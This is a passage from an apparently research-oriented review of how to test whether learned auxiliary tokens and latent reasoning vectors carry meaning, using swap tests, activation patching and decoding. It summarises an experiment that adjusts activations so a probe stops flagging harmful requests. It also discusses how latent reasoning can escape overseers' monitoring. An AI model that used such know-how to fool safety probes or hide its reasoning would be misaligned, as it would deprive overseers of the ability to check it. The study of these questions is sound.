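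Truncation keeps the remaining tokens in order, so it doesn't test the effect of order. It removes both the identities and the positions of the later tokens, so part of the 6-point drop could come from losing the computation at those positions. Padding the trace to its original length with one repeated token would restore the positions. The drop is smaller than for reasoning in words, but this doesn't mean that auxiliary tokens are more robust, because 32 tokens are a much smaller share of a long written argument than of an auxiliary trace.

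The effect of reordering is weak evidence that the tokens have separate meanings that combine, though Ramji and colleagues call it "compelling evidence of learned compositional behavior". In the made-up languages, reversing the symbols does the most damage to language C, whose symbols have no separate meanings, and none to language B, whose symbols do have them.

Trained networks can behave the same way. Chaabouni and colleagues studied a language with a posdis of only 0.05, in which every position gave similar amounts of information about both attributes. Shuffling the symbols within each message reduced the receiver's accuracy on complete objects from nearly 100% to 0%, both in this language and in a much more orderly one with a posdis of 0.70. Success on new combinations doesn't prove that symbols have separate meanings either, since receivers correctly named more than 98% of unseen objects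 in languages with a posdis as low as 0.02.

A useful control would replace the whole trace with one from another problem. If accuracy again fell to about 83%, reordering would have done no more damage than removing the message. Evidence that the tokens have separate meanings would have to be more specific. Someone who knows language A can predict that reversing K P turns a red square into a blue circle. Nobody has a comparable dictionary for the abstract tokens, but an experimenter could find short runs that recur in many traces, then compare moving a run as a block with scattering its tokens. If the runs work as units, scattering should reduce accuracy more, provided that both changes move the same number of tokens equally far.

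## Swapping tokens and tracing them to the circuit

For the arithmetic tokens, unlike the abstract ones, the ten column labels provide a tentative dictionary. A swap test checks whether such a dictionary predicts what the model writes:

1. State what a token means, for example "a carry arrives in the next column".
2. Run the model on a second problem, the donor, and note the token it writes before a chosen digit.
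3. Put that token in the same place in the first problem, the recipient, and write down the digit that the stated meaning predicts.
4. Let the model continue, and count how often the prediction holds over many pairs of problems.

The predicted answer is informative because it is usually arithmetically wrong. A model that did not use the token would still get the sum right, and a model that was merely disrupted could write any digit. Zhu and colleagues ran this kind of test on written-out carries, whose meaning they knew in advance.

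### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues gave such tests a formal basis in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021). They describe both the network and a proposed algorithm as causal models, in which an equation computes each variable from the others. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In an interchange intervention, the value comes from a run on a different input.

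*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) gives a small example of an intervention. A logical rule receives the inputs "false" and "true" and returns "false". If we set its intermediate variable V₁ to "true", it returns "true". A network that computes the same rule outputs −1.2 on these inputs, which counts as "false" because it is below zero. If we change one of its activations, h₁, from −0.34 to 1.34, the output rises to 0.48, which counts as "true". In this case, h₁ corresponds to V₁.

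One case proves little, so *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) requires the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. For a carry token, the condition is

N(r, token from d) = A(r, carry from d) for every r and d

where N is the network, A is the addition algorithm, r is the recipient and d is the donor. Trained networks rarely agree with an algorithm in every case. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) therefore measures the fit by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of pairs for which the two outputs match. (Papers often call the recipient the "base" and the donor the "source", but *CAuSE* (2025) uses the two words the other way round.)

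This accuracy depends on which pairs the experimenter chooses. In random sums, a carry arrives in about half of the columns, so donor and recipient have the same carry about half the time. For those pairs, the swap should change nothing, so a model that ignores the token passes. The table shows the expected scores when we test the claim that a token means "a carry arrives" or "no carry arrives".

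| What the model does with the token | All random pairs | Only pairs whose carries differ |
|---|---|---|
| Reads it as the carry | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores it | About 50% | 0% |
| Reads it as the next digit | 10% | 10% |

The test should therefore use only pairs for which the claim predicts a change. Pairs with the same carry are still useful as a control, because a change there would show that the token also does something else.

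*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* also uses interchanges during training, to give a network the causal structure of a chosen algorithm. An experimenter could use this method to build a positive control for auxiliary tokens, by training a small arithmetic model so that K means "a carry arrives". If K failed the swap test in that model, the test would probably be at fault.

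Auxiliary tokens are easier to swap than activations because the experimenter doesn't have to find where the network stores them. A swapped token also brings nothing else from its original problem, since the K from 347 + 256 is the same symbol as the K from any other sum. If a model writes K before a 6 in one problem and before a 3 in another, at the same answer position, K can't just stand for the digit. Counting which digits follow K is enough to show this, but only a swap can show whether the model uses K as a carry.

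### A swap that separates a carry from a digit

Suppose the recipient is 352 + 146 = 498. Its tens digits add to 9, and no carry arrives. The donor is 128 + 137 = 265. Its tens digits add to 5, and a carry makes the tens digit of the answer 6. We move the token before that digit to the same place in the recipient.

| How the model uses the token | Tens digit | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A carry arrives | 0 | 408 |
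| The next digit is 6 | 6 | 468 |
| Not at all | 9 | 498 |

The hundreds digit stays at 4 because the model has already written it.

Now suppose the donor is 147 + 156 = 303. Its tens column is a US column, where a carry passes through digits that add to 9, so the donor's digit is 0. If its token means "a carry arrives", the recipient's tens digit becomes 0. If the token means "the next digit is 0", the tens digit also becomes 0. The swap can't separate the two meanings. In general, for a donor column that receives a carry, the two predictions are

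carry: (SA of the recipient + 1) mod 10

digit: (SA of the donor + 1) mod 10

where SA is the last digit of the column's own sum. They differ only if the two columns have different values of SA.

This matters for t21, the purest of the arithmetic tokens, because more than 90% of its uses are in US columns. There are few other donors for it, so an experimenter should vary the recipient instead. Suppose the recipient's thousands digits add to 7 and no carry arrives. Swapping in t21 should then produce an 8 if the model reads the token as a carry, or a 0 if it reads the token as a digit. A 0 would mean that later steps treat t21 as an instruction to write 0, even though it appears almost only in cascades.

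Another reason to use recipients whose digits don't add to 9 is that, when they do, a digit the model has already written can contradict the new token. In 352 + 146, the tens digits add to 9, so a carry into the tens would also produce a carry into the hundreds. But the model has already written a 4 in the hundreds column, which is 3 + 1 with no carry. A model that attends to both the 4 and the new token may keep the 9 in the tens column. A 9 would therefore be only weak evidence that the model doesn't read a carry, although a 0 would be strong evidence that it does. In a column that adds to 7, an arriving carry changes the digit to 8 and leaves the column to its left unchanged, so nothing contradicts the token.

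The experimenter also has to decide in advance how to handle the tokens after the swap. If the model writes new ones, they may correct the change or spread it. The next digit is the cleanest measure of the swap's effect because no other token comes between them.

### Repairs by trial and error

Yu and colleagues instead swapped tokens to correct the arithmetic model's mistakes. For each wrong answer, they replaced the token at each of the first five answer positions with each of the 29 other tokens in the codebook, for a total of 145 swaps per problem. They counted a position as repairable if at least one of its 29 swaps made the answer correct.

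| Answer position | Wrong answers that some swap repairs |
|---|---|
| Millions, hundred thousands, ten thousands | 27–31% |
| Thousands | 8% |
| Hundreds | 2% |

These results show that changing one token can change the answer. They don't test what any token means, because there is no prediction of which of the 29 tokens should work. A token for "carry", a token for "the next digit is 0" and a token that happens to disrupt the model in the right way would all count as successes.

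A repair rate also needs a chance level, and Yu and colleagues don't give one for this experiment. If each alternative token has an independent probability p of repairing an answer, at least one of 29 succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)²⁹

Suppose a swapped token had no meaning and merely made the model write a random digit, after which the rest of the answer came out right. Then p would be 10%, and some swap would repair 95% of the answers. The reported rates are far below this, so most swaps evidently don't work like a random digit. But a rate of 30% requires a p of only 1.2%, or about one lucky swap in 80. (Tokens with similar effects would succeed or fail together, in which case the average p would have to be somewhat higher.)

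Many carry errors also leave only two plausible digits, one with the carry and one without. Any disturbance that switches the model from its most likely digit to the second most likely could then repair the answer. A fairer test would use the dictionary to compare tokens that usually accompany carries with equally common tokens that don't. If a carry is missing, the tokens that accompany carries should repair the answer much more often.

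Yu and colleagues suggest that repairs are rarer at the thousands and hundreds because those positions depend on carries from further away. However, the model writes the highest digit first, so the first positions depend on the most distant carries. A simpler explanation is that a swap can't change digits the model has already written. If the model begins 1,000,027 with a 0, no swap at the thousands can make the answer right. Late positions would therefore have low repair rates even if their tokens had clear meanings.

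The best single rule was to replace t16 with t25 at the hundred thousands. It repaired 10 wrong answers and broke 5 correct ones, a net gain of 5 out of 2,600 problems. Yu and colleagues picked this rule after seeing the results, from up to 3,335 possible rules (23 tokens in use, 29 replacements for each and five positions). Even for one rule chosen beforehand, if repairs and breaks were equally likely, 10 or more of the 15 changes would be repairs about 15% of the time. The rule would be more convincing if it also worked on problems not used to select it.

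The count also conflicts with the accuracies reported elsewhere in the paper. Yu and colleagues place these changes in the three groups with the deepest carry cascades, where the intact model gets 99, 99 and 97 problems out of 100 right. It therefore makes only five errors in these groups, too few for the swaps to have repaired ten. The swap results may come from another training run or a larger test set.

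The main text reports the 27–31% rate for "carry-heavy examples", while the appendix reports it for carry-heavy positions. If the errors are the intact model's, there are about 117 of them, and 58 come from the two groups of deep borrow cascades. A rate over all errors would then depend on borrows at least as much as on carries.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the tokens make it possible to correct the model without changing its weights. This holds when the user already knows the correct answer and can try each swap until one works. To correct answers to new problems, a user would need a rule that identifies both the mistake and the right replacement. The only published rule makes one correct answer wrong for every two wrong answers it fixes.

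### Moving tokens between addition and subtraction

Yu and colleagues also report a result of 93.5% for a "cross-operation transplant", compared with 75.5% for a random baseline. They describe the experiment only in a parenthesis in the main text, and don't specify how many tokens they moved, in which direction, or what the percentages measure. The appendix on arithmetic doesn't cover it.

If the percentages are accuracies, the random baseline must be milder than the random replacement of all seven tokens, which left only 12.3% of answers correct. Perhaps it changed only one token per problem. A result of 93.5% would then mean that a token from the other operation did almost no harm. This could be because carries and borrows share a code, or because many of the transplanted tokens were the same as the ones they replaced. If the percentages count successful predictions, the result might be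 strong evidence for a shared meaning, but the paper gives no prediction.

A clear version of the test would start with a subtraction column such as 7 − 2 that receives a borrow, so its digit is 4. The recipient could be an addition column that receives no carry, such as 3 + 4.

| What the token means | Digit in the addition |
|---|---|
| Something arrives from the right, so adjust the digit for this operation | 8 |
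| Subtract one | 6 |
| The next digit is 4 | 4 |
| Nothing the model uses in an addition | 7 |

Addition and subtraction may not share a code. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* reports that a mixed model without auxiliary tokens represents a borrow along almost the same direction in its activations whether the answer is positive or negative (a cosine of about 0.9, where 1 means identical). The direction for a carry in addition is nearly unrelated (about 0.21). This result comes from one training run of one model, and a model with auxiliary tokens could learn something else.

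### Quantities a model represents but doesn't pass on

After a token swap, the activations at the token's position can still depend on the recipient's digits. To find out what information later positions use from those activations, an experimenter has to swap the activations too. Darade and Thorat show how to do this when the activations contain several plausible intermediate results.

Their models have to give one digit of a number N written in base B:

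y = ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ mod B

The brackets mean "round down", and D is the digit's position, counted from 0 at the right. For N = 255, B = 16 and D = 1, 255 divided by 16 is 15.94, which rounds down to 15. Dividing 15 by 16 leaves a remainder of 15, so the answer is 15. Darade and Thorat trained three ten-layer transformers on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models got 99.83% of answers right on combinations of numbers and bases held out of training.

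The formula suggests a step-by-step procedure, and linear probes found each step's result in the network. For comparison, Darade and Thorat tried to predict these results directly from N, B and D with a linear function.

| Quantity | Best probe (R²) | Where | Directly from N, B and D (R²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bᴰ | 1.00 | Position of D, layer 0 | 0.25 |
| N / Bᴰ | 0.96 | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
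| ⌊N / Bᴰ⌋ | 0.96 | Position of D, layer 2 | 0.50 |
| The answer | 0.94 | Output position, layer 9 | 0.33 |

The procedure looks convincing so far because the quantities appear roughly in the expected order and are far easier to read from the activations than from the inputs.

Darade and Thorat next blocked the answer positions from attending to the position of D in different sets of layers. Blocking layers 4 to 9 had almost no effect. Accuracy was still 91% with layers 2 to 9 blocked, but it fell to 35% when they also blocked layer 1. The answer therefore depends mostly on what its positions read from D's position in the early layers, while the quotient is easiest to decode slightly later. This difference in timing is only suggestive, because probes could already recover much of the quotient in the earliest layers.

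In the decisive test, Darade and Thorat changed only what the answer positions read. An attention head uses a key vector from each earlier position, which determines how much weight that position gets, and a value vector, which is the information the head takes from it. For the answer positions only, they replaced the keys and values from D's position with those of a donor problem, and they left the activations at D's position unchanged.

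Suppose the donor has N = 100 instead of 255, with the same base and position. Its quotient rounds down to 6, so if the answer positions relied on the quotient stored at D, the model should answer 6 instead of 15. But as described earlier, only donors with a different D changed the answer. Since each of the three intermediate quantities depends on N, B or both, the answer positions can't have relied on any of them stored at D.

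Exchanging layer 1 alone had a weaker effect. The models gave the donor's answer 68% of the time and kept the original 25% of the time, so other layers also pass on D. A search for the attention links that matter found mostly separate routes for N, B and D, which meet only at the answer positions. The search found 18 links between positions across the three models, and 17 of them appeared in all three.

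Darade and Thorat emphasise that their claim rules out only one route, in which the model computes the quotient at the position of D and sends it on. The answer positions might still compute the quotient themselves after receiving all three inputs, and the paper doesn't work out what happens there.

The same design would work at the auxiliary positions of an addition model. One donor would differ from the recipient only in whether a carry arrives in the column, and another only in the column's two digits. Only the first donor should change the answer if later steps use just the carry from the auxiliary position, but both should if later steps use the finished digit. The experimenter would have to copy the activations before the last layer, so that the model can still combine them with the column's digits.

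### Finding the components that write and read a token

If a token passes the swap test, we know how it affects the answer but not which parts of the network produce the token or respond to it. An experimenter can find those parts by activation patching, which replaces one component's output with its output from a run on another input. In the earlier example, a model writes K before the 6 in 347 + 256 = 603 and P before the 5 in 342 + 256 = 598.

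To find which components write the token, the experimenter runs the model on 347 + 256 and replaces one component's output with the output that component produces on 342 + 256. If the model now writes P instead of K, that component helps determine the token. A control takes the replacement output from 346 + 256 = 602, which has a different units digit but the same carry, so the token should remain K.

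To find the components that read the token, the experimenter runs the same problem twice, changing only the token from K to P. If copying a component's output from the P run into the K run changes the 6 to a 5, that component transmits or uses the information the token carries.

Path patching narrows this down to single connections. The experimenter changes only what one later component receives from an earlier one, rather than changing the earlier component's output for the whole network. A head may send a carry to one component and something unrelated to another, and path patching can separate the two.

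Quirke and colleagues applied these methods to carries in models without auxiliary tokens. They first searched each model for components that attend to the right digits at the right time, then checked by ablation (disabling a component) that each one mattered. On four models, they went on to trace the resolved carry, SV, which takes the lower columns into account. Quirke and colleagues report the following:

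- When they exchanged activations so that only the deciding carry changed, exactly the affected answer digit changed. Donors with the same carry had no such effect.
- Path patching showed that several attention heads deliver the carry to the place where the model computes the digit. No single head is necessary.
- The carry comes from positions near the end of the question. The model doesn't fetch it from the equals sign.
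- When they moved the carry signal gradually from "no carry" to "carry", the output jumped from one digit to the other at a threshold. The model treats the carry as a yes-or-no value, even though its activations vary continuously.

They also checked whether the components on their map were enough to do the task. In a five-digit model, they kept 48 of 152 components and replaced the output of each of the other 104 with its average. The model retained 94% of its accuracy on additions, but none when they kept random sets of 48 components instead. In a harsher test, they kept the mapped components and replaced the others' outputs with outputs from different questions, and the model retained 62%.

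The map of the six-digit mixed model was incomplete. With only the mapped components, the model kept about half of its accuracy on subtractions with positive answers and 37% on those with negative answers. The search had missed several heads that deliver borrows, because disabling any one of them made little difference. Patching them as a group changed the digit every time. Restoring about ten components brought subtraction accuracy back to at least 94%, whereas adding components at random had little effect until about 80 had been added.

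If three components read the auxiliary token K, testing one component at a time may find none of them. In an eight-digit model, by contrast, a single head delivered the borrow, so redundancy can vary between models that do the same task equally well.

Quirke and colleagues show how the carry reaches the answer and what happens to it there, but they haven't found a head that selects the column that determines the carry. In models for longer numbers, the probes can't separate the carry clearly enough to locate its source. The tests of whether the mapped components suffice used only one training run per model type.

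An auxiliary-token model needs one further test to show that the token connects its writers to its readers. The experimenter repeats the patch that turned K into P but forces the token to stay K. If the model still writes 6, the carry reaches the digit through the token. If it writes 5, the carry bypasses the token, and K only indicates that there is a carry.

### Does a match with the labels recover the circuit?

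Yu and colleagues claim that their model "independently rediscovers" the three-way carry state that Quirke and colleagues found inside their networks. Their evidence is a list of matches between tokens and carry states, such as t21 and t6 with the uncertain state in additions. They didn't trace any token to the components that write or read it.

| Question | Quirke and colleagues, on the carry | Yu and colleagues, on the tokens |
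|---|---|---|
| Does it match the expected labels? | The activations form three clusters | Some tokens have high purity |
| Does changing it change the digit as predicted? | Yes, with matched controls | Swaps without a predicted digit |
| Which components compute it? | Search and ablation | No test |
| Which connections deliver it? | Path patching | No test |
| Are those components enough? | Mostly, for addition | No test |

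A match with labels can't establish a shared circuit, because different circuits can produce the same labels. A model could compute the whole answer first and then output t21 whenever the thousands digit is 0 and the problem is an addition. On a test set full of cascades, its tokens would look much the same as those of a model that passes a carry from column to column.

The timing doesn't fit well either. Quirke and colleagues' algorithm has resolved every column by the equals sign. Yu and colleagues' model writes its tokens after the equals sign, where a token for "uncertain" would be of little use and one for the resolved carry would help more. The counts for t21 given earlier also fit a resolved carry or a digit better than the uncertain state.

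Yu and colleagues' main model is also smaller than the models in which Quirke and colleagues traced the carry. It has one head per layer, so it can't divide the work among several heads in a layer as those models do. It may instead spread the steps of a similar algorithm over more positions, using the tokens as intermediate results. That would be a more interesting finding than a copy of the known circuit, but it couldn't be detected from label counts alone.

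The missing tests should be fairly easy because the model is small. Apart from the part that chooses the tokens, it has only two attention heads and two feed-forward layers at each position, so an experimenter could patch each one, alone and in pairs. The best place to start is t21 at the thousands digit, with recipients whose digits don't add to 9. If the digit rises by one, the next step is to find the components that make the model choose t21 and check that they respond to the carry. If the model writes 0 instead, there is no carry token to trace at that position, even if t21 looks pure in the counts.

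## Applying the tests to language models

For an addition problem, a program can calculate which digit a swapped token should produce. A school science question has no agreed steps for a program to follow, so researchers have instead compared learned tokens with the question's topic, or with a description written by a person or another model.

Neither topic labels nor descriptions are a good substitute for a list of sub-tasks. Suppose a question gives an animal's two alleles for fur length and asks for its genotype. The model has to recall what a genotype is, find the alleles in the question and match them to an answer option. All of these steps have the topic "biology". A symbol that always marked the matching step would appear in every subject, so its topic purity would be no better than chance, while a symbol that only marked biological vocabulary could score 100%. A program can check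 descriptions in arithmetic, where several of the published ones turned out to fit badly, but for a science question someone has to read the examples and judge the fit.

### Codes that steer a language model

The "codes" in Yu and colleagues' language models are vectors added to activations, so they add no positions and are not auxiliary tokens. The routing head picks one of 32 codes for each chunk of four tokens in the question and the response. The model still writes its explanation in ordinary words.

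Yu and colleagues trained six models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of four question sets. The table shows the average gain over ordinary fine-tuning, in percentage points, calculated from the published scores.

| Question set | One code | 32 codes |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.1 | 6.5 |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 3.7 | 10.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 2.3 | 6.2 |
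| CSQA (common sense) | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| All 24 combinations of model and question set | 2.4 | 6.6 |

The full codebook beat ordinary fine-tuning in all 24 combinations. With one code, the model has nothing to choose between, so that gain may come partly from the training objective, which has the model predict each text both with and without the vector. The remaining 4.2 points seem to require more than one code to choose from. In the three smaller models that Yu and colleagues tested with several codebook sizes, four codes closed almost half the gap between one code and 32, and eight codes closed about two thirds.

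The size of the gain is less certain than these averages suggest. Yu and colleagues report each model's best layer, and they compared layers using the same ScienceQA scores that appear in the main results. In the smallest model, the best layer scored 55.3%, while the other nine scored between 47.2% and 50.2% and ordinary fine-tuning scored 48.0%. In the largest model, every layer they tried beat fine-tuning by at least nine points. The paper also gives two sets of scores for the one-code models that differ by up to 3.5 points for the same model and question set, so a difference of two or three points in a single combination means little.

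### Topics and repeated text

On ScienceQA, runs of adjacent codes had higher topic purity than the 0.17 expected by chance, and purity rose with run length. Yu and colleagues conclude that longer combinations of codes are more specialised, but some of the trend may arise because long runs are rare.

Repeated text may matter more than rarity. Two of the published examples ask which of two passages contains a vague pronoun reference. As printed, the passages differ only in whether Ariel or Lauren requests a permit to remove some branches, and both examples show the same 14 codes for the question. So a long run of codes can recur because the same sentences recur, and sentences about vague pronouns all belong to one topic.

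An experimenter could check this by keeping one question from each group of near-copies and counting again. They could also compare the runs of codes with runs of ordinary text tokens. If four-word phrases are just as topic-specific, the codes may be only a coarse transcription of the text.

### Switching the codes off

Two interventions on ScienceQA can show whether the codes affect the answers, which the topic counts can't. Yu and colleagues set the strength of the added vectors to zero in one test and replaced each chosen code with a random one in the other. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of ordinary fine-tuning.

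| Model | Fine-tuning without codes | Codes on | Codes off | Random codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.0% | 55.3% | 49.1% | 50.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 56.4% | 64.1% | 57.7% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.4% | 72.3% | 60.1% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.8% | 80.6% | 63.2% | 68.9% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 38.0% | 49.1% | 36.2% | 37.8% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 56.7% | 63.3% | 59.9% | 60.7% |

Switching the codes off lowers the scores of the four Qwen models by between 6.2 and 17.4 points, and those of the two Llama models by 12.9 and 3.4. All six end up close to the level of ordinary fine-tuning. This result is much easier to interpret than the arithmetic knockout, which left 0.1% of answers correct. The language models still work without their codes, probably because one term of the training objective trains them to predict text without codes. The drop in score is therefore a reasonable estimate of what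 the codes contribute.

In every model, random codes do less harm than no codes. On average they cause about three quarters as much loss, so most of the benefit depends on which code the model adds, and the rest seems to come from adding any of the learned vectors. This split is rough because a code that the model never selected in training would still have its initial zero vector, so drawing it at random would be the same as switching the codes off for that chunk.

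### Removing one code at a time

Yu and colleagues also removed codes one at a time from the four Qwen models, testing four codes in each. Another code took the removed code's place wherever the model would have used it. The average loss of accuracy ranged from 0.7 to 2.7 points across the models.

Removing a code raised accuracy on some topics, which the averages don't show. In Qwen3-0.6B, removing code 0 raised accuracy by 3.6 points on biology and lowered it by 4.0 on physics. It also raised accuracy by 4.8 points on writing strategies in Qwen3-1.7B and by 9.8 points on chemistry in Qwen3-4B, though code 0 is a different code in each model. Yu and colleagues conclude that individual codes have topic-specific effects.

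Some of these effects could be chance. Suppose a topic has 100 questions and removing a code changes ten answers, each equally likely to go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. The net change has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points, so changes of four or five points would be common across several models, codes and topics. The 9.8-point change for chemistry would be harder to explain by chance, unless the topic has few questions.

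Part of the effect may also come from introducing replacement codes that the model rarely uses, the same problem that random replacement has in arithmetic. Qwen3-1.7B normally uses about ten of its 32 codes, but in one published response with code 0 removed, 14 codes appear that are absent from the model's three intact examples.

Yu and colleagues also describe what some codes do. They say code 0 makes Qwen3-0.6B answer with a visible trait when the question asks for a genotype. When asked for an animal's genotype for fur length, the model answers "short fur", but with code 0 removed it correctly answers "FF". Each description rests on three examples, all selected because removing the code turned a wrong answer into a right one. Code 0 makes up 20 of the 80 codes printed for the response in the fur example, so its role is probably broader than described.

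This description can be tested on other questions that ask for the visible trait, where "short fur" is the right answer. If code 0 favours visible traits over symbols, removing it should make the model answer some of those questions with "FF". If removing it simply improved the model's biology in general, it would not cause these errors.

### What token frequencies can show

The abstract tokens of Ramji and colleagues have only the frequencies mentioned earlier, without topics or descriptions. These frequencies roughly follow a power law, with the token F much more frequent than the rest. The distribution had a similar shape with other codebook sizes, most clearly the larger ones, where many tokens go almost unused. Ramji and colleagues suggest that the model reuses some tokens for common concepts and reserves others for rare ones.

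A power law in token frequencies is weak evidence that the extra tokens carry sub-tasks, because the frequencies don't depend on which token goes with which problem. If we randomly reassigned the model's traces to different problems, they would no longer carry information about those problems, but the frequency curve would be exactly the same.

Meaningless processes can also produce power laws. Suppose someone hits 26 letter keys and a space bar at random, with equal probability. A particular word of L letters then has probability 27^−(L+1), and there are 26^L words of that length. Each extra letter makes a word 27 times rarer and multiplies the number of such words by 26, so frequency falls roughly as

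frequency ∝ rank^(−log 27 / log 26) ≈ rank^(−1.01)

That is almost exactly the pattern for words in natural language, although the typist means nothing.

For single tokens, feedback in training is a more likely cause. Reinforcement learning rewards every token in a successful attempt, so a token that happens to be common is rewarded more often and can become even more common. The warm-up has similar feedback because the model trains on tokens it wrote itself.

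Ramji and colleagues' comparison supports this explanation. When they skipped the warm-up, a different token, T, became the most common, even though that model did no better than the original on any of the three main benchmarks. The frequencies fitted a power law less well, and several other tokens were nearly as common as T. But use was still uneven, which shows that a model can come to use some tokens more than others without any sign that it has learned to reason with its codebook. Yu and colleagues' frequencies are weaker evidence still, because their training objective explicitly rewards a power law.

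The effect of codebook size is more informative. On HotpotQA, the warmed-up models' scores improved almost steadily as Ramji and colleagues increased the codebook from one symbol to 64, and declined beyond that. This suggests that the choice of token matters, not just the extra positions, but it doesn't show that each token has a stable meaning.

### Vectors that can be decoded

The best evidence for readable content comes from models that don't use discrete tokens. In a method called Coconut, the model feeds the activation vector from its last layer back in as the next input, without first choosing a token. A similar method, CODI, also passes the vector through a small extra network. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, trained two small language models, GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B, with each method. Every model produced six such vectors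 before its answer.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed the vectors by stopping the reasoning early and forcing an answer. On two sets of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same final answer without any vectors, while models that reasoned in words needed 47% to 98% of their reasoning. The models did need at least some of their vectors on arithmetic word problems, so the researchers tried to decode only the vectors for arithmetic.

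They decoded each vector by comparing it with the vectors the model uses to score its output vocabulary and listing the ten closest tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves three crosswords at ten minutes each and eight sudokus at five minutes each. The expected steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. The number 30 is the top match for one vector, and 40 is the top match for a later one. A search program then worked backwards from the answer, checking that the numbers needed for each step appeared before its result.

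The search recovered a complete expected solution in as many as 65% to 93% of cases when the models answered correctly, and less often when they answered incorrectly. The search has many chances to succeed, because each vector supplies ten candidates and the typical problem has five accepted solutions. The fairest baseline would be how often the search finds the solution to a different problem with numbers of similar size.

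Dilgren and Wiegreffe also developed a test that doesn't need a known solution. It starts with a guess at the step a vector might encode, changes the numbers in the problem, and checks whether the decoded numbers change as expected. If Carmen solved four crosswords, for example, the 30 should become 40. They found a verified chain of steps for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. This is stronger evidence than a match with a fixed solution, because it shows that the vectors change with the numbers in the problem. It doesn't show that the answer depends on the decoded number. Testing that would require changing the vector itself.

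Readable vectors don't necessarily improve the answers. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained further models that could answer directly, reason in words or reason with vectors, with the same training data for all three modes. On the arithmetic problems, reasoning with vectors scored 5.9 points higher than answering directly in one model and 0.9 points higher in another, but slightly lower in the other two. Reasoning in words scored higher than reasoning with vectors in all four models, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

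We shouldn't expect Ramji and colleagues' abstract tokens to be as readable as the vectors that Coconut and CODI produce. Those methods learn from written solutions, and their vectors lie in the same space as the model's ordinary vocabulary, so the vocabulary can be used to decode them. It can't be used to decode the symbol F, but an experimenter might be able to decode the activations at F's position this way. If those activations contained intermediate results while the identity of F revealed nothing, the useful content would be in the activations.

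### Vectors that make little difference

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about Coconut. They fine-tuned four language models with seven or eight billion parameters on logic puzzles, then tested them on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They swapped the reasoning between questions, so that a model had to answer one question after the reasoning for another. The table shows accuracy before and after the swap.

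| Model | Reasoning in words | Answers changed | Reasoning with vectors | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 62.8% → 43.4% | 52.8% | 60.9% → 61.0% | 17.9% |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 75.2% → 25.3% | 73.1% | 39.7% → 40.6% | 7.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 75.2% → 37.3% | 62.3% | 71.3% → 69.9% | 11.4% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70.5% → 23.7% | 74.9% | 74.4% → 71.0% | 23.1% |

Vectors from the wrong question changed up to 23% of the answers but hardly affected accuracy. In two of the four models, the changes helped as often as they hurt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vectors are placeholders and that the model computes the answer without them.

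The comparison with written reasoning exaggerates the difference. A written argument often includes its answer, and a model that copies the wrong option from an argument it did not generate will do no better than chance. Two of the models fell to about that level, which is 25% with four options. A vector that held one intermediate step would have a smaller effect even if the model used it.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the models harmful requests and adjusted the activations of either the written reasoning or the vectors until a probe no longer classified the request as malicious. In the two LLaMA models, adjusting the written reasoning changed the response as intended in 50% and 58% of cases, compared with 5% and 0% for the vectors. In Qwen, the rates were 12% and 10%. Each model had only five vectors to adjust, whereas written reasoning usually has many more tokens,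 so part of the gap may reflect how much of the input the experimenters changed.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhang and colleagues trained the vectors on a logic task and then used them on unrelated questions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that models don't need the vectors on that logic task, so there was little reason for the vectors to hold anything useful about the unrelated questions. The decodable vectors came from arithmetic, where the models had learned to use them. Whether a learned token has readable content may depend on the task as much as on the method, so there is reason to run a knockout on each new task before interpreting the tokens.

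Neither study tested discrete tokens. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (2026) proposes converting continuous reasoning vectors into discrete tokens and adding a decoder to make them easier to interpret. (Its method, Discrete Latent Reasoning or DLR, is different from the DLR of Yu and colleagues.) A decoder may produce a sensible explanation for a token that the model doesn't use, so its explanations would need the same swap tests as any other description.

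### What an overseer could inspect

These questions matter for monitoring because people who oversee language models often check the models' written reasoning for mistakes or bad intentions. Ramji and colleagues see discrete tokens as a middle ground between written reasoning, which takes a lot of computation, and computation that is entirely hidden. They hope the tokens will provide a new interface for monitoring and auditing. Yu and colleagues similarly argue that a routing decision is a visible symbol that an overseer can record or replace without first searching the activations for it.

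Some researchers worry that latent reasoning methods remove written reasoning that people can already read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe describe growing safety concerns about models that don't reason in words, and cite a call by Korbak and colleagues (2025) to preserve reasoning that overseers can monitor. They acknowledge that written reasoning doesn't always match what the model does, but consider it an important signal for deciding how far to trust an answer. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that latent reasoning can look like a real process while the model relies on shortcuts, such as which answer option tends to be correct.

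The worry applies much more to Ramji and colleagues' method than to Yu and colleagues' science models. The science models add codes but still write out explanations that an overseer can read. Ramji and colleagues replace the written reasoning with at most 128 symbols that nobody can translate. They recommend the method for settings where the reasoning doesn't need to be readable, which seems to exclude settings where an overseer relies on reading it.

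An untranslated trace still has some uses. It is short enough to store for every answer, and software could flag unusual traces or learn which patterns tend to precede mistakes. However, an overseer who received a warning wouldn't know what the model was doing wrong. The software would also miss anything the model passed on through its activations without changing the tokens.

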